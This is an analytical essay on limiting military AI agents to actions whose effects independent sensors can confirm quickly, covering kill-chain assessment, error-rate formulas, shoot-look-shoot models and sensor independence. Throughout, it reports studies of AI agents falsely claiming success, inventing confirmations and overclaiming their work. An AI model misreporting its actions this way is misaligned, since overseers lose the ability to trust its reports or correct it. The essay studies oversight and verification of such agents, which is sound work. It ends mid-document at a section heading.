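# Restricting AI autonomy to military actions whose effects can be confirmed quickly, cheaply and independently

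## The proposed rule and the ideas it rests on

Companies and armed forces are building and testing AI agents for military use. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to software tools, so that its output can move a drone or retask a radar as well as produce text. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, quotes the US Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy, in which the department promises agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

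Agents of this kind are fast, and they are also unreliable. One of their faults matters especially for weapons: they sometimes report an action as complete when it is not. A military that wants the speed has to decide which actions, if any, it will let an agent take with nobody approving each one. The confirmation rule is one possible answer:

> An AI system may carry out a military action without a human decision on that particular action only if the action belongs to a class whose effects independent sensors can confirm quickly and cheaply.

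The "only if" in the proposed rule makes confirmability a necessary condition, so an action that passes may still be unlawful or foolish, and a commander may still forbid it. The rule applies to classes of actions alike in means, target and setting, because a person who graded every action separately would be making the decision that the rule does away with. Strikes by a small drone on unarmoured vehicles on an open road in daylight might form one class. Strikes by the same drone on the same vehicles under trees at night would belong to another, since a camera overhead would show much less. A sensor is independent if the faults, data or deception that mislead the agent do not also mislead the sensor. The rule sets no numbers for "quickly" and "cheaply", and much of the dispute about it is over what numbers a military would choose.

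### One strike, followed through

Suppose a commander tells an agent to cut off fuel to an armoured unit. The agent finds a fuel truck on an open road and calls a strike tool with the truck's coordinates. The tool returns "executed". The agent writes "fuel truck destroyed" in its log and turns to the next task. A minute later, a second drone with its own camera and data link passes over the road. Its pictures show a fresh crater and the truck driving away.

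The line in the log is the agent's report, and it is false. The word "executed" is a tool receipt, a record that a software tool accepted or executed a command, and it is true because the missile did launch. The physical effect is what happened to the truck, which in this case was nothing. The military result is the change in the armoured unit's fuel supply. That supply might have stayed the same even if the truck had burned, because ten others got through. The second drone's camera can show what happened to the truck but not whether the unit's fuel supply changed.

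*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a careful receipt system in which the surrounding software issues exactly one signed receipt for each tool call, covering the tool's name, its input and output, and the time. If an agent invents a call, no receipt matches it, and if it claims five results when the receipt records three, the discrepancy can be detected. This defends against an agent that misreports what its tools returned. It would not solve the problem in the example, though, because a signed receipt would prove only that a strike command for those coordinates was sent at that time, which is not in dispute.

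*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports an experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It separately varied whether one step in a task had taken effect and whether the agent's history held a success or failure receipt for that step. When the effect was missing, agents finished 28% of the tasks under a false success receipt and 45% under an accurate failure receipt. When the effect was present, they finished 49% under a success receipt and 38% under a failure receipt. The agents didn't rely only on the receipts, since under a success receipt they issued the request again in 53% of cases when the effect was missing, against 10% when it was present. But they could check the effect in a database, which isn't possible for a truck on a road unless somebody has put a sensor over it.

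Ordinary civilian failures look much like the fuel truck case. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a repository and reported "Done". Each of those steps had succeeded, but the agent had pushed to the wrong place, and the change the user had asked for was still undelivered. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking travel described a confirmation page it had never checked, created two real calendar events from the supposed details and told its user that the booking was complete. The calendar events are the worrying part because the agent had already acted on its own false report. Similarly, a military agent that has wrongly logged a truck as destroyed may send a convoy down the same road.

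The confirmation rule addresses these failures, which are also easy to provoke. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when researchers withdrew a needed tool and assigned the unfinished step to another system. All of this evidence comes from office and software tasks, so applying it to weapons is an inference. The inference seems fair because the agent is in the same position, with a command, a return value and no direct view of the outcome.

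### What counts as autonomy

Autonomy here means that a system selects and carries out an action without a human deciding on that particular action. If a commander sends an AI agent to stop fuel trucks in a certain valley, and the agent chooses which truck to strike and when, the strike is autonomous because the commander decided only on the mission.

Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to bring AI into weapons, which is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph addressed to the US Department of War, argues that humans are always in control of such weapons because they design them, give them their missions and determine when and where to use them. That is reasonable as a claim about responsibility. The International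 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) takes a compatible view of the law on this point, holding users answerable for every strike that an autonomous weapon might make while it is active, "whoever or whatever" triggers it. But a commander cannot use either position to decide which strikes to leave to the machine. The narrower question of who chose a particular target, such as a truck, is more useful for that decision.

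The definition is broad enough to cover an anti-personnel mine, which selects its victim with no human decision but contains no AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies points out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (2025) that most definitions of autonomous weapons also cover some existing weapons that states already regard as legal. The confirmation rule avoids this difficulty only because it is limited to AI systems. The definition is also rather narrow in that it excludes a system that recommends a target to an officer for approval, however little thought the officer gives it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that people who over-rely on such decision-support systems can become passive approvers. A military could therefore satisfy the confirmation rule on paper by having an officer approve, with little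 scrutiny, every action that would otherwise fail it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, which developers can make independently of how capable the agent is. The confirmation rule depends on this separation, because it would deny autonomy to a very capable agent when nobody can check the outcome, but grant it to a mediocre one when camera footage can confirm the result.

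### Why a language-model agent differs from a mine

A mine, or an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles, has a fixed function. Its designers chose the trigger and the response in advance, and they could test the response's effects on a range. According to Davidovic, older battlefield software shared this limit even when it was much more elaborate, because programmers had to anticipate each condition, such as an object crossing a perimeter, before deployment. A language-model agent can take goals in plain language during an operation. For example, a commander can tell it that one of several trucks probably holds a hostage and ask which one. If ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent could set its own sub-goals for surveillance and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.

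It is unclear how far armed forces have taken this. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management platform, has a language-model agent at its centre. The direction is clearer, since the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

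An agent with a dozen tools can combine them into actions that no designer listed, so permission for the agent as a whole would cover far too much. HCSS takes a similar view of weapons in general. Because autonomous capabilities can go into virtually any weapon, it argues, regulators should look at capabilities and not only at whole weapons systems. The confirmation rule is more specific still, granting permission by class of action.

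The agent's way of working also shows where the rule would take hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the basic loop as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Everything depends on what the agent observes in that last step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), E the environment and U the person or institution that delegates authority. A tool receipt reaches the model through H. The truck is in E. An agent that reads "executed" and moves on has completed its loop without any information about the truck. Zhu and Cai accordingly call an outcome verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own narrative can check it.

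Davidovic concludes that some language-model agents, particularly those that fuse data and manage battles in lethal settings, cannot be justified under current and foreseeable conditions, because they take over the initiative and interpretation that human judgment is supposed to supply. The confirmation rule is more permissive and does not address part of her worry. A second camera can confirm that the truck burned, but the choice of target depends on whether the truck was carrying fuel for an armoured unit or for a hospital, and a picture of the wreck may come too late to help with that choice.

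### How the US military checks its own strikes

Armed forces faced the gap between firing a weapon and knowing what it did long before AI, and they train specialists to deal with it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out the American method, called combat assessment, in instruction CJCSI 3162.02A. The syllabus of the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) devotes five training days to it.

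The assessment begins with the weapon hit, meaning whether the munition arrived and where. Battle damage assessment (BDA), the estimate of what the attack did to the target, then proceeds in three phases. The first covers physical damage. In the example, analysts would ask whether the truck is burning, dented or intact. The second covers function, in this case whether the truck can still deliver fuel. A truck with a scorched cab and a sound tank perhaps can after a tow. The third covers the target system, the larger network to which the target belongs. Here analysts try to judge whether the armoured unit is running short of fuel. Collateral damage assessment covers harm to people and objects that were not the target. The process leads to a re-attack recommendation, the advice on whether to strike again.

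The instruction also distinguishes physical damage from other changes to a target. Physical damage is usually immediate and easy to recognise, but other changes may be slow to appear and hard to recognise. For example, a jammed radio looks the same from the air as a working one, and if it goes silent, its operators may have stopped transmitting for reasons unrelated to the jamming.

The confirmation rule is ambiguous under this scheme, because "effects" could refer to any of the three phases. Many strikes on visible objects would qualify if it means physical damage, but hardly any action would if it means the effect on the target system, because judging that can require intelligence from many sources and a long wait. Under the workable reading, whoever authorises a class of actions must name the intended effect beforehand, and sensors must be able to show whether it occurred. For the fuel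 truck, this would be a physical or functional effect, such as "vehicle immobilised". Human analysts would still assess the military result, as they do now, and much of the collateral damage, because a camera trained on the truck may miss people in the ditch beside it.

### Relatives of the rule in civilian AI

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a close civilian counterpart to the proposed rule, called contract-first decomposition, under which a person or an AI system delegates a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system breaks it into smaller pieces until each can be verified by an available check, such as an automated software test. This works less well in war. A commander can split "cut off the fuel" into checkable strikes on single trucks, but confirming every strike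 would not confirm a fuel shortage.

Military writers have also come close to this idea. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, notes that agents' errors can accumulate over long sequences of actions. It calls for verification at intermediate steps and a limit on how far an agent may proceed unsupervised. However, the proposal concerns decision support and does not use confirmability to determine which actions an agent may take alone.

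*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, sets the maximum autonomy for a class of actions by five properties: how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, how little time there is for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. The confirmation rule keeps only the independent check. The strike on the truck scores badly on the full set because it is lethal and irreversible, and the enemy has good reason to put out decoys. If a competent person has time to review it, the framework would require human approval for each strike, however good the cameras are. If there is no time, the answer is less clear. The criteria allow some urgent actions solely because an independent check exists, but the framework describes the actions pre-authorised in such cases as reversible, with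 bounded consequences.

Reversibility is the most important of the five in that framework, because an error that can be undone is only a setback. A security program that blocks the wrong computer can unblock it. No sensor can undo a missile strike, so the case for the confirmation rule has to rest on how a prompt and reliable report of one action affects errors in the actions that follow.

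## How quick confirmation limits an unreliable agent's errors

The case for the confirmation rule rests on a feedback loop. The agent acts, a sensor observes the result, and software outside the agent compares the result with the intended effect. If they match, the agent continues; otherwise it repeats the action or halts. In the fuel truck example, if pictures showed the truck driving away, the agent would either strike again or stop all strikes until someone found out why the missile missed.

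Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, built a loop like this for agents that copy and delete files across a network of storage sites. Before the agent starts, an operator sets a machine-checkable condition, such as a file of the right size at site B, and a deadline of 30 seconds. A separate program reads the state of the sites every three seconds and does not show its readings to the agent. It reports the result as "fulfilled", "violated" or, when the readings are too poor to decide, "not determined", so a failed reading never counts as success. Its next step depends on the apparent cause of the failure. If the agent named the wrong site, the program sends it back with the right one, but if the agent did its part and the network is slow, the program waits and checks again. A military loop would similarly need to distinguish a miss, which requires another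 missile, from smoke over the target, which requires another look.

### Counting the errors

How much checking limits an agent's errors depends on how long each check takes. Suppose an agent converts map coordinates incorrectly and puts every missile 200 metres north of its target, while its log shows nothing unusual. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a close analogue in software. When files had shifted by a single line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of them without producing an error message.

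Say that the agent takes r actions an hour, that a sensor flags each wrong action with probability s, and that the report on each action takes d hours to arrive. On average, the first action to be flagged is number 1/s in the sequence, just as the first six on a die comes on average at the sixth throw. The agent doesn't stop there, because the report is still on its way. It takes another r·d actions in the meantime, all of them wrong. The expected total is therefore

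wrong actions before the halt = 1/s + r·d.

If an agent takes 60 actions an hour and a sensor catches 90% of its errors, 1/s is about 1.1. With a ten-second reporting delay, r·d is about 0.17 and the total is about 1.3. With a 24-hour delay, r·d is 1,440 and the total is about 1,441.

Over most of this range, the delay matters far more than the quality of the sensor. A sensor that misses half of all errors but reports in ten seconds lets through 2.2 wrong actions, while a perfect sensor that takes an hour lets through 61. Shortening the delay eventually brings little benefit. In this example the two terms are equal at a delay of 67 seconds, and below that most of the total comes from 1/s, which does not depend on the delay.

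The rate r has to include every agent that shares the fault. If fifty drones run the same faulty software at 60 actions an hour each, r is 3,000 an hour, and even a ten-second delay allows about nine wrong actions, assuming the halt stops all fifty at once.

The value of 1/s also cannot fall below one, because a sensor can report on an action only after the agent has taken it. The rule therefore always allows at least one error, and in the formula a wasted missile and a missile that hits a hospital each count as one. A check before the action could prevent some of these first errors. Althoubi's checker for computer commands caught 95.8% of invalid commands before they ran, but it also flagged 10% of valid ones. It tested only whether a command was valid, not whether it was the right one to give. A military equivalent might reject coordinates outside the area of operations, but it would accept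 the coordinates of the wrong truck within it.

### Gating

Gating means forbidding the next action until a sensor has confirmed the effect of the last one. This removes the r·d term, because the agent takes no actions while it waits. What remains is 1/s, or about 1.1 wrong actions in the example, whatever the delay. But the agent can then take at most one action per delay:

| Confirmation delay | Wrong actions without gating | Wrong actions with gating | Fastest pace with gating |
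|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.3 | 1.1 | 360 an hour |
| 5 minutes | 6.1 | 1.1 | 12 an hour |
| 1 hour | 61 | 1.1 | 1 an hour |
| 24 hours | 1,441 | 1.1 | 1 a day |

When confirmation takes ten seconds, the gate barely slows the agent, since the cap is six times the rate at which the agent acts anyway. If confirmation takes 24 hours, an agent that could take 1,440 actions a day is limited to one, which a commander facing a faster enemy may find intolerable.

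A middle course is to limit how many actions can await confirmation at once. If the limit is m, the agent can take up to m actions per delay, and the expected number of wrong actions is at most 1/s + m − 1. With a five-minute delay, a limit of two would allow up to 24 actions an hour, and the expected number of wrong actions would be at most about 2.1.

A gate also changes which sensor errors matter. It stays shut if no report arrives, so the agent can wrongly proceed only if the sensor confirms an effect that didn't occur. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) proves this for software agents. An agent that can declare itself done only after a check has run and passed will never falsely report success, as long as the check never passes a failure and the checked conditions together amount to the goal. A check that wrongly rejects good work can only stall the agent. In war, a wrong rejection could do more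 than stall the agent, because it might lead to a second missile strike on a wreck with rescuers around it.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the fault persists. If a random tenth of an agent's missiles are duds, halting after a failure leaves the next missile with the same one-in-ten chance of failing. Confirmation then helps only because somebody can repeat the strike.

It also assumes that the sensor's misses are independent, so that each new error brings another chance of detection. If the sensor misses every error caused by a particular fault, the agent will continue until it runs out of ammunition. Suppose the agent has 200 missiles and there is a one-in-ten chance that its fault is of this kind. The expected number of wrong strikes at a ten-second delay is then about 21 instead of 1.3, even though the sensor still catches 90% of errors on average across all faults.

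Finally, the order to halt must reach the agent over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming, and any time lost there counts towards d. The order must also stop the agent from acting, and it can't recall missiles already in flight.

### Shoot-look-shoot

Air defence uses a version of the loop called shoot-look-shoot, in which the defender fires at an incoming missile or drone, observes the result, and fires again only if the threat has survived. Operations researchers have modelled the tactic for more than fifty years. In air defence, checking the result before firing again mainly saves ammunition.

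Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, give a recent version of the model. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability p. The defender plans a series of salvos of n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, with a look after each, and N is the total number of interceptors in the plan. A threat leaks through only if every interceptor misses, so

leakage = (1 − p)^N.

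The defender fires the second salvo only if the whole of the first has missed, and the third only if the first two have missed, so

interceptors used on average = n₁ + n₂(1 − p)^n₁ + n₃(1 − p)^(n₁ + n₂) + …

Leakage therefore depends on how many interceptors the defender is prepared to fire at each threat, while looking between shots reduces how many it actually fires. Suppose each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, a value Atkinson and Kress regard as pessimistic. Firing two interceptors together uses two per threat and lets 9% of threats through. Firing one, looking, and firing a second only if needed uses an average of 1.3 per threat and lets the same 9% through.

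Atkinson and Kress assume that the defender never receives a false kill report, which says a threat was destroyed when it was not. They consider this reasonable for interceptors because of the physical nature of the engagement. Suppose instead that 5% of misses produce a false kill report. The first interceptor misses 30% of the time. In 5% of those cases, the defender wrongly stops firing, so 1.5% of all threats get through. In the other 95%, it fires again and misses 30% of the time, so about another 8.6% of all threats get through. The total is about 10%.

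| Firing plan (p = 0.7) | Interceptors used on average, no false reports | Leakage, no false reports | Leakage, 5% false kill reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at once | 2.0 | 9% | 9% |
| One, look, one | 1.3 | 9% | 10% |
| Three at once | 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| One, look, two | 1.6 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| One, look, one, look, one | 1.4 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

Even with the false reports, a defender who fires one interceptor, looks, and fires two more if the threat appears to have survived uses fewer interceptors and lets fewer threats through than a defender who fires two at once. The comparison is closer when both can fire at most two, because looking first then saves about 68 interceptors for each additional threat that gets through. At the $2 million to $10 million that Atkinson and Kress quote for an interceptor, that saves at least $136 million, which is well worth it if the threat is a cheap drone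 heading for an empty field but not if it is heading for a hospital.

Most of the saving comes from the first look. Atkinson and Kress suggest that a defender should pay for the radar and command links needed for one look, but that further looks might not be worth the cost. They also assume that the defender has time to look. A defender may have only one chance to fire at short-range rockets, and an attacker can reduce the number of looks by launching from closer.

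Looking at the result of each shot can also show that the assumed kill probability, p, is wrong. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) reports that the American Patriot interceptor apparently had a kill probability of between 0.09 and 0.25 in the 1991 Gulf War, far below the original estimates. Five misses in a row will happen about 0.2% of the time if p is 0.7, but about a third of the time if p is 0.2. A run of misses is therefore strong evidence of a common fault, and Wilkening points out that firing more interceptors cannot fix a fault that affects every shot, such as a failure to track the target. This suggests that the agent should shoot again after a single miss, which is usually bad luck, but halt after several in a row until someone has investigated.

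### Experiments on agents' false reports

Several experiments have tested whether language-model agents do better when something checks the actual state of the system. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, ran agents through matched pairs of tasks with the same starting state, model and injected fault. The fault was a misleading reply from a tool, which might report success when nothing had changed, or failure when the change had gone through. In only one run of each pair, the agent had access to verified evidence about the outcome. Over 144 pairs, verification reduced incorrect final claims, including false reports of both success and failure, by 27.8 percentage points.

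The reduction varied widely between models, from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang attributes the zero to GPT's more conservative reporting, which already avoided the false claims that the check was meant to catch. Better models would still need the confirmation rule, because caution only stops an agent from claiming too much, and a commander still needs to know whether the truck is moving. Wang argues that better reasoning cannot guarantee the right next step when two states of the world look identical through the tool but call for different steps.

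Checking also helps prevent agents from repeating actions that have already worked. The military equivalent would be a second strike on a vehicle that is already burning. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports 300 simulated runs with one small Google model, on two office tasks at three levels of fault. At the highest level, agents that simply retried after an unclear reply duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. When the software checked the state before allowing a retry, both figures fell to 20%. In a smaller comparison, checking without any retry did about as well as checking and then retrying.

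Orzechowski and colleagues tested file-copying agents on a live network, using seven models. Without a gate, 23 of 56 copying tasks missed the deadline even when the network was healthy. Some models had given a site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal code. The service accepted the call and its health signals stayed green, but the state of the target site did not change. With the gate, the agents eventually completed every task on the healthy network, and no later reading contradicted a completion that the gate had accepted. When the experimenters added a 35-second delay, which made the 30-second deadline impossible to meet, the tasks that the loop couldn't resolve were marked "unverified" rather than "done".

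These checkers were simple programs reading exact data. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tests a less accurate checker on simulated retail tasks. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Rejection cut the share of all episodes that ended in an accepted false completion from 57% to 21%. In the error formula, setting s to 0.61 gives a 1/s of about 1.6, which is still small. The false alarms are a bigger problem, because a checker that rejects 17% of correct actions would interrupt an agent that made no errors about once every six actions, and soldiers might well start to ignore the checker.

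It matters that the checker looks at the world and not at the agent's account of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, the agent claimed success in 45% and 48% of the failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. This suggests that independent checks reduce false claims, but telecom was the only setting of its kind and may differ in other ways. The stronger finding is that AI judges were poor at spotting false successes from transcripts of the runs. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing language misled them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found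 agents' accounts of their own work unreliable. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and for every model most of the reports on those runs were misleading.

A check can also come too soon. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after a trial succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. A radar that goes silent after a strike presents the same problem, since its crew may have switched it off for ten minutes. Under the rule, faster confirmation is therefore better only if the effect has had time to settle.

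### What software tests leave out

These experiments all took place in software, but robotics gives a better idea of how hard it is to judge a physical effect from camera images. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had AI models control a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks and judge from camera images and robot feedback when each task was done. A hidden program then checked the physical result. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one set of supporting software and in 11 of 41 with another. In some failed attempts the robot had completed the commanded motions. As with a tool receipt, carrying out the command did not guarantee the intended effect, and here the agent misjudged the result even with camera images.

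A separate AI judge watching the footage does not solve the problem either. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings if a robot had succeeded at its task, using 2,197 attempts, mostly by real robots. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The models did very well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact. They also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. A judge with that tendency assessing weapon strikes would report kills that had not happened.

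More specialised judges can do better in familiar settings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model on some 52,000 robot episodes, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of one familiar robot. On recordings from laboratories and robots it had not seen, it scored 0.890 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale that Advani used for the transcript judges, slightly below the 0.900 of the model it was built from. A military that tested its damage-assessment software on its own ranges could likewise find it less accurate abroad. These results don't undermine the error formula, but they make the value of s from a software experiment a poor guide to its value over a battlefield.

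### Learning when to trust the agent

Quick feedback also helps people judge the agent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert has had the chance to learn those regularities through practice with rapid and clear feedback. They reached this agreement from different starting points, as Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgements were often good, while Kahneman was known for work on confident judgements that turned out badly. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

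Kahneman and Klein wrote about people's judgement in their own fields, so applying their conditions to trust in a machine is a modest extension. An officer who sees within a minute whether each strike worked can learn that the agent is reliable on open roads and poor in villages. But if the officer is supervising an agent that runs a propaganda campaign, the results may take months and could have many other causes, so the officer will probably form an opinion of the agent on little evidence.

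If an agent takes 300 actions in a class and a perfect sensor finds no failures, its commander can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. At 60 actions an hour, collecting that evidence takes five hours. If the sensor catches only 61% of failures, the commander can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.6%. A 24-hour delay would yield just as many results, but the enemy might have changed its camouflage or the developer might have updated the model before the results arrived. If no clear reports ever arrive, even a year of operation would give no one grounds to trust the agent.

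The requirement for a regular environment is especially hard to meet in war, because the enemy is trying to break the regularities. If the enemy learns that the agent counts a vehicle as destroyed when its cameras show it burning, it can light fires beside intact vehicles. A good record is therefore evidence of the agent's reliability only in the conditions in which the agent earned it. A commander who stopped confirming effects because the last 300 actions had gone well would have no way of noticing when those conditions changed.

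## What the sensors must deliver: speed, low cost and independence

Before authorising a class of actions, a military could set numerical thresholds for the speed, cost and independence of confirmation, then check on a test range whether its sensors meet them.

### Fast

Whether a delay is short enough depends partly on how often the agent acts. If a commander will tolerate only one unconfirmed action at a time, an agent that acts 60 times an hour needs each report within a minute. For fifty drones that share the same software and each act at that pace, the limit falls to 1.2 seconds.

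The limit also depends on how quickly an undetected failure does harm. If a sensor wrongly reports a parked fuel truck as destroyed, an hour's delay in correcting it may not matter much. An incoming ballistic missile allows far less time. If the first interceptor reaches it 60 seconds before impact and a second would need 35 seconds to get there, the defender has less than 25 seconds to learn of a miss and fire again. Gating does not help, because the missile keeps falling while the agent waits. An action class should therefore pass only if the delay is short enough on both counts.

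Taking a picture is only part of the delay in confirming an effect. The sensor also has to get into position, the effect has to settle, a person or program has to interpret the image, and the result has to travel back. Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, describe a US military programme to speed up this process. During a 2002 exercise in Korea, its staff found delays of up to four hours in posting damage assessments to the command's website. They also found a 24-hour backlog of mission reports, because the simulation and the users' databases handled different versions of the same message format. A faster camera would have solved neither problem. The figures are too old to estimate today's delays, but the same causes could slow any network that joins systems from different services.

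A test should therefore time the whole path under heavy load. The average delay can mislead. Suppose a network delivers reports in ten seconds 99% of the time but takes a day the other 1%, so the average is nearly 15 minutes. A time limit would contain the damage by stopping the agent if no report arrives within a minute.

### Cheap

Confirmation costs money, but surveillance time is often scarcer, because a drone checking an old target isn't looking for a new one. Diehl and Sloan describe a constant dispute between staff who wanted aircraft and satellites to search for the next day's targets and staff who wanted them to check that day's strikes. Some commanders preferred to search, and accepted a computer's prediction of what a precision weapon would have done. Their opponents replied that a prediction could not establish whether the target still worked, or whether the strikes had achieved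 their purpose against the larger system it belonged to.

A simple model shows when a look pays for itself. Let F be the drone time needed to find a target, L the drone time needed to look at it after a strike, and p the chance that a strike destroys it. A force that never looks needs 1/p strikes for each target it destroys, and has to find a target each time, so it spends F/p. A force that looks finds the target once, then strikes and looks until the target is destroyed, so it spends F + L/p. Looking therefore saves drone time if

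L < F(1 − p).

If finding a target takes ten minutes and 70% of strikes succeed, checking the result of each strike saves time if the check takes less than three minutes. With ten drones, a force would destroy about 42 targets an hour if it never checked, about 47 with two-minute checks and about 35 with five-minute checks. This assumes that a missed target stays where it is, that the sensor is accurate and that the force has plenty of ammunition.

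Under this model, the commanders who preferred to search have a point, because if 95% of strikes succeed, a look saves time overall only if it takes less than 30 seconds. But the 95% describes a weapon that is working properly, and the confirmation rule exists largely for occasions when something has gone wrong. If an agent puts every missile 200 metres north of its target, p falls to zero, and nobody will know unless somebody looks. So "cheap" has to mean that the force can spare the drone time to look even when looking doesn't save time. With 95% accuracy and two-minute looks, confirmation raises the drone time spent on each destroyed target by about 15%, which a commander can reasonably accept in order to catch such failures.

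Since 2005, small camera drones have made it much cheaper to observe a target, at least within their range. But Diehl and Sloan note that damage from smaller weapons is harder to detect, so each observation takes longer. Some sensors also remain scarce. Collins (2026), the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the new Long Range Discrimination Radar distinguishes warheads from other objects, tracks them, assesses hits and helps to monitor objects in space. During a large raid, checking a missile already struck presumably leaves the radar less time for the next one.

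### Independent

How far a commander can trust a kill report depends on how often the weapon destroys its target, as well as on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose that 70% of strikes destroy their targets, and that the sensor correctly reports 95% of kills but also reports 10% of misses as kills. Out of 1,000 strikes, 700 are kills and 300 are misses. The sensor reports 665 of the kills and 30 of the misses as kills, so 95.7% of its kill reports (665 of 695) are correct.

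A second sensor with the same accuracy can reduce the 30 false reports if a target counts as destroyed only when both sensors report a kill. If their errors are independent, the second sensor repeats only a tenth of the false reports, which leaves three. If the sensors share every error, all 30 remain.

| Sensors | Kills confirmed, out of 700 | False kill reports, out of 300 misses | Kill reports that are right |
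|---|---|---|---|
| One | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |
| Two, with independent errors | 632 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Two, one copying the other half the time | 648 | 16.5 | 97.5% |
| Two, sharing every error | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |

The second sensor also raises the number of destroyed targets that go unconfirmed from 35 to 68, and the agent may strike these again. The second sensor is more useful when the weapon is less reliable. If only 20% of strikes succeed, a kill report from one sensor is right about 70% of the time, while agreement between two independent sensors is right about 96% of the time.

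A second independent sensor reduces errors far more when the first has blind spots than when it has none. If the first has none, adding the second might raise s from 0.9 to 0.99, which lowers 1/s in the error formula only from 1.11 to 1.01. In the earlier example of an agent with 200 missiles and a possible fault that its sensor never detects, the average was about 21 wrong strikes. If a second sensor catches 90% of the errors caused by that fault, the average falls to about 1.2.

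Two sensors can have different manufacturers and still make the same mistakes:

| What the sensors share | How both can be wrong | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Target track | Both drones fly to the agent's mistaken coordinates and film the wrong truck burning | Shift the track by 200 metres and see whether the checking drone reports a problem |
| Image-recognition model | The same software labels a scorched but working truck "destroyed" in both videos | Run the software on footage of known misses from both cameras |
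| Network | A fault attaches the current time to an old picture | Replay old pictures during an exercise |
| Operator | An officer who expects a kill sees one in both videos | Ask another officer who hasn't seen the agent's report |
| Deception | Both cameras film a decoy | Hide decoys among the real targets |

Even sensors with nothing in common can fail together if the conditions are bad for both. Suppose two cameras each misreport 2% of misses as kills in clear air and 50% through smoke, and that smoke covers one target in six. Each camera then has an average error of 10%. Both will be wrong on the same miss 4.2% of the time, almost always because of smoke, compared with the 1% you would get by multiplying the averages. This is a good reason to grant permission for narrow classes of action and to measure the sensors' errors separately in each class.

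The most direct test of independence is to count joint errors. If each sensor wrongly reports 10% of misses as kills and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about ten of 1,000 known misses. If both are wrong in 50, the sensors share a source of error, even if their specifications list separate parts. Analysts can also lose the benefit of independent sensors by habitually relying on one kind of source. In the Korean exercise, according to Diehl and Sloan, analysts assessed damage almost entirely from images, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other sources.

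### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

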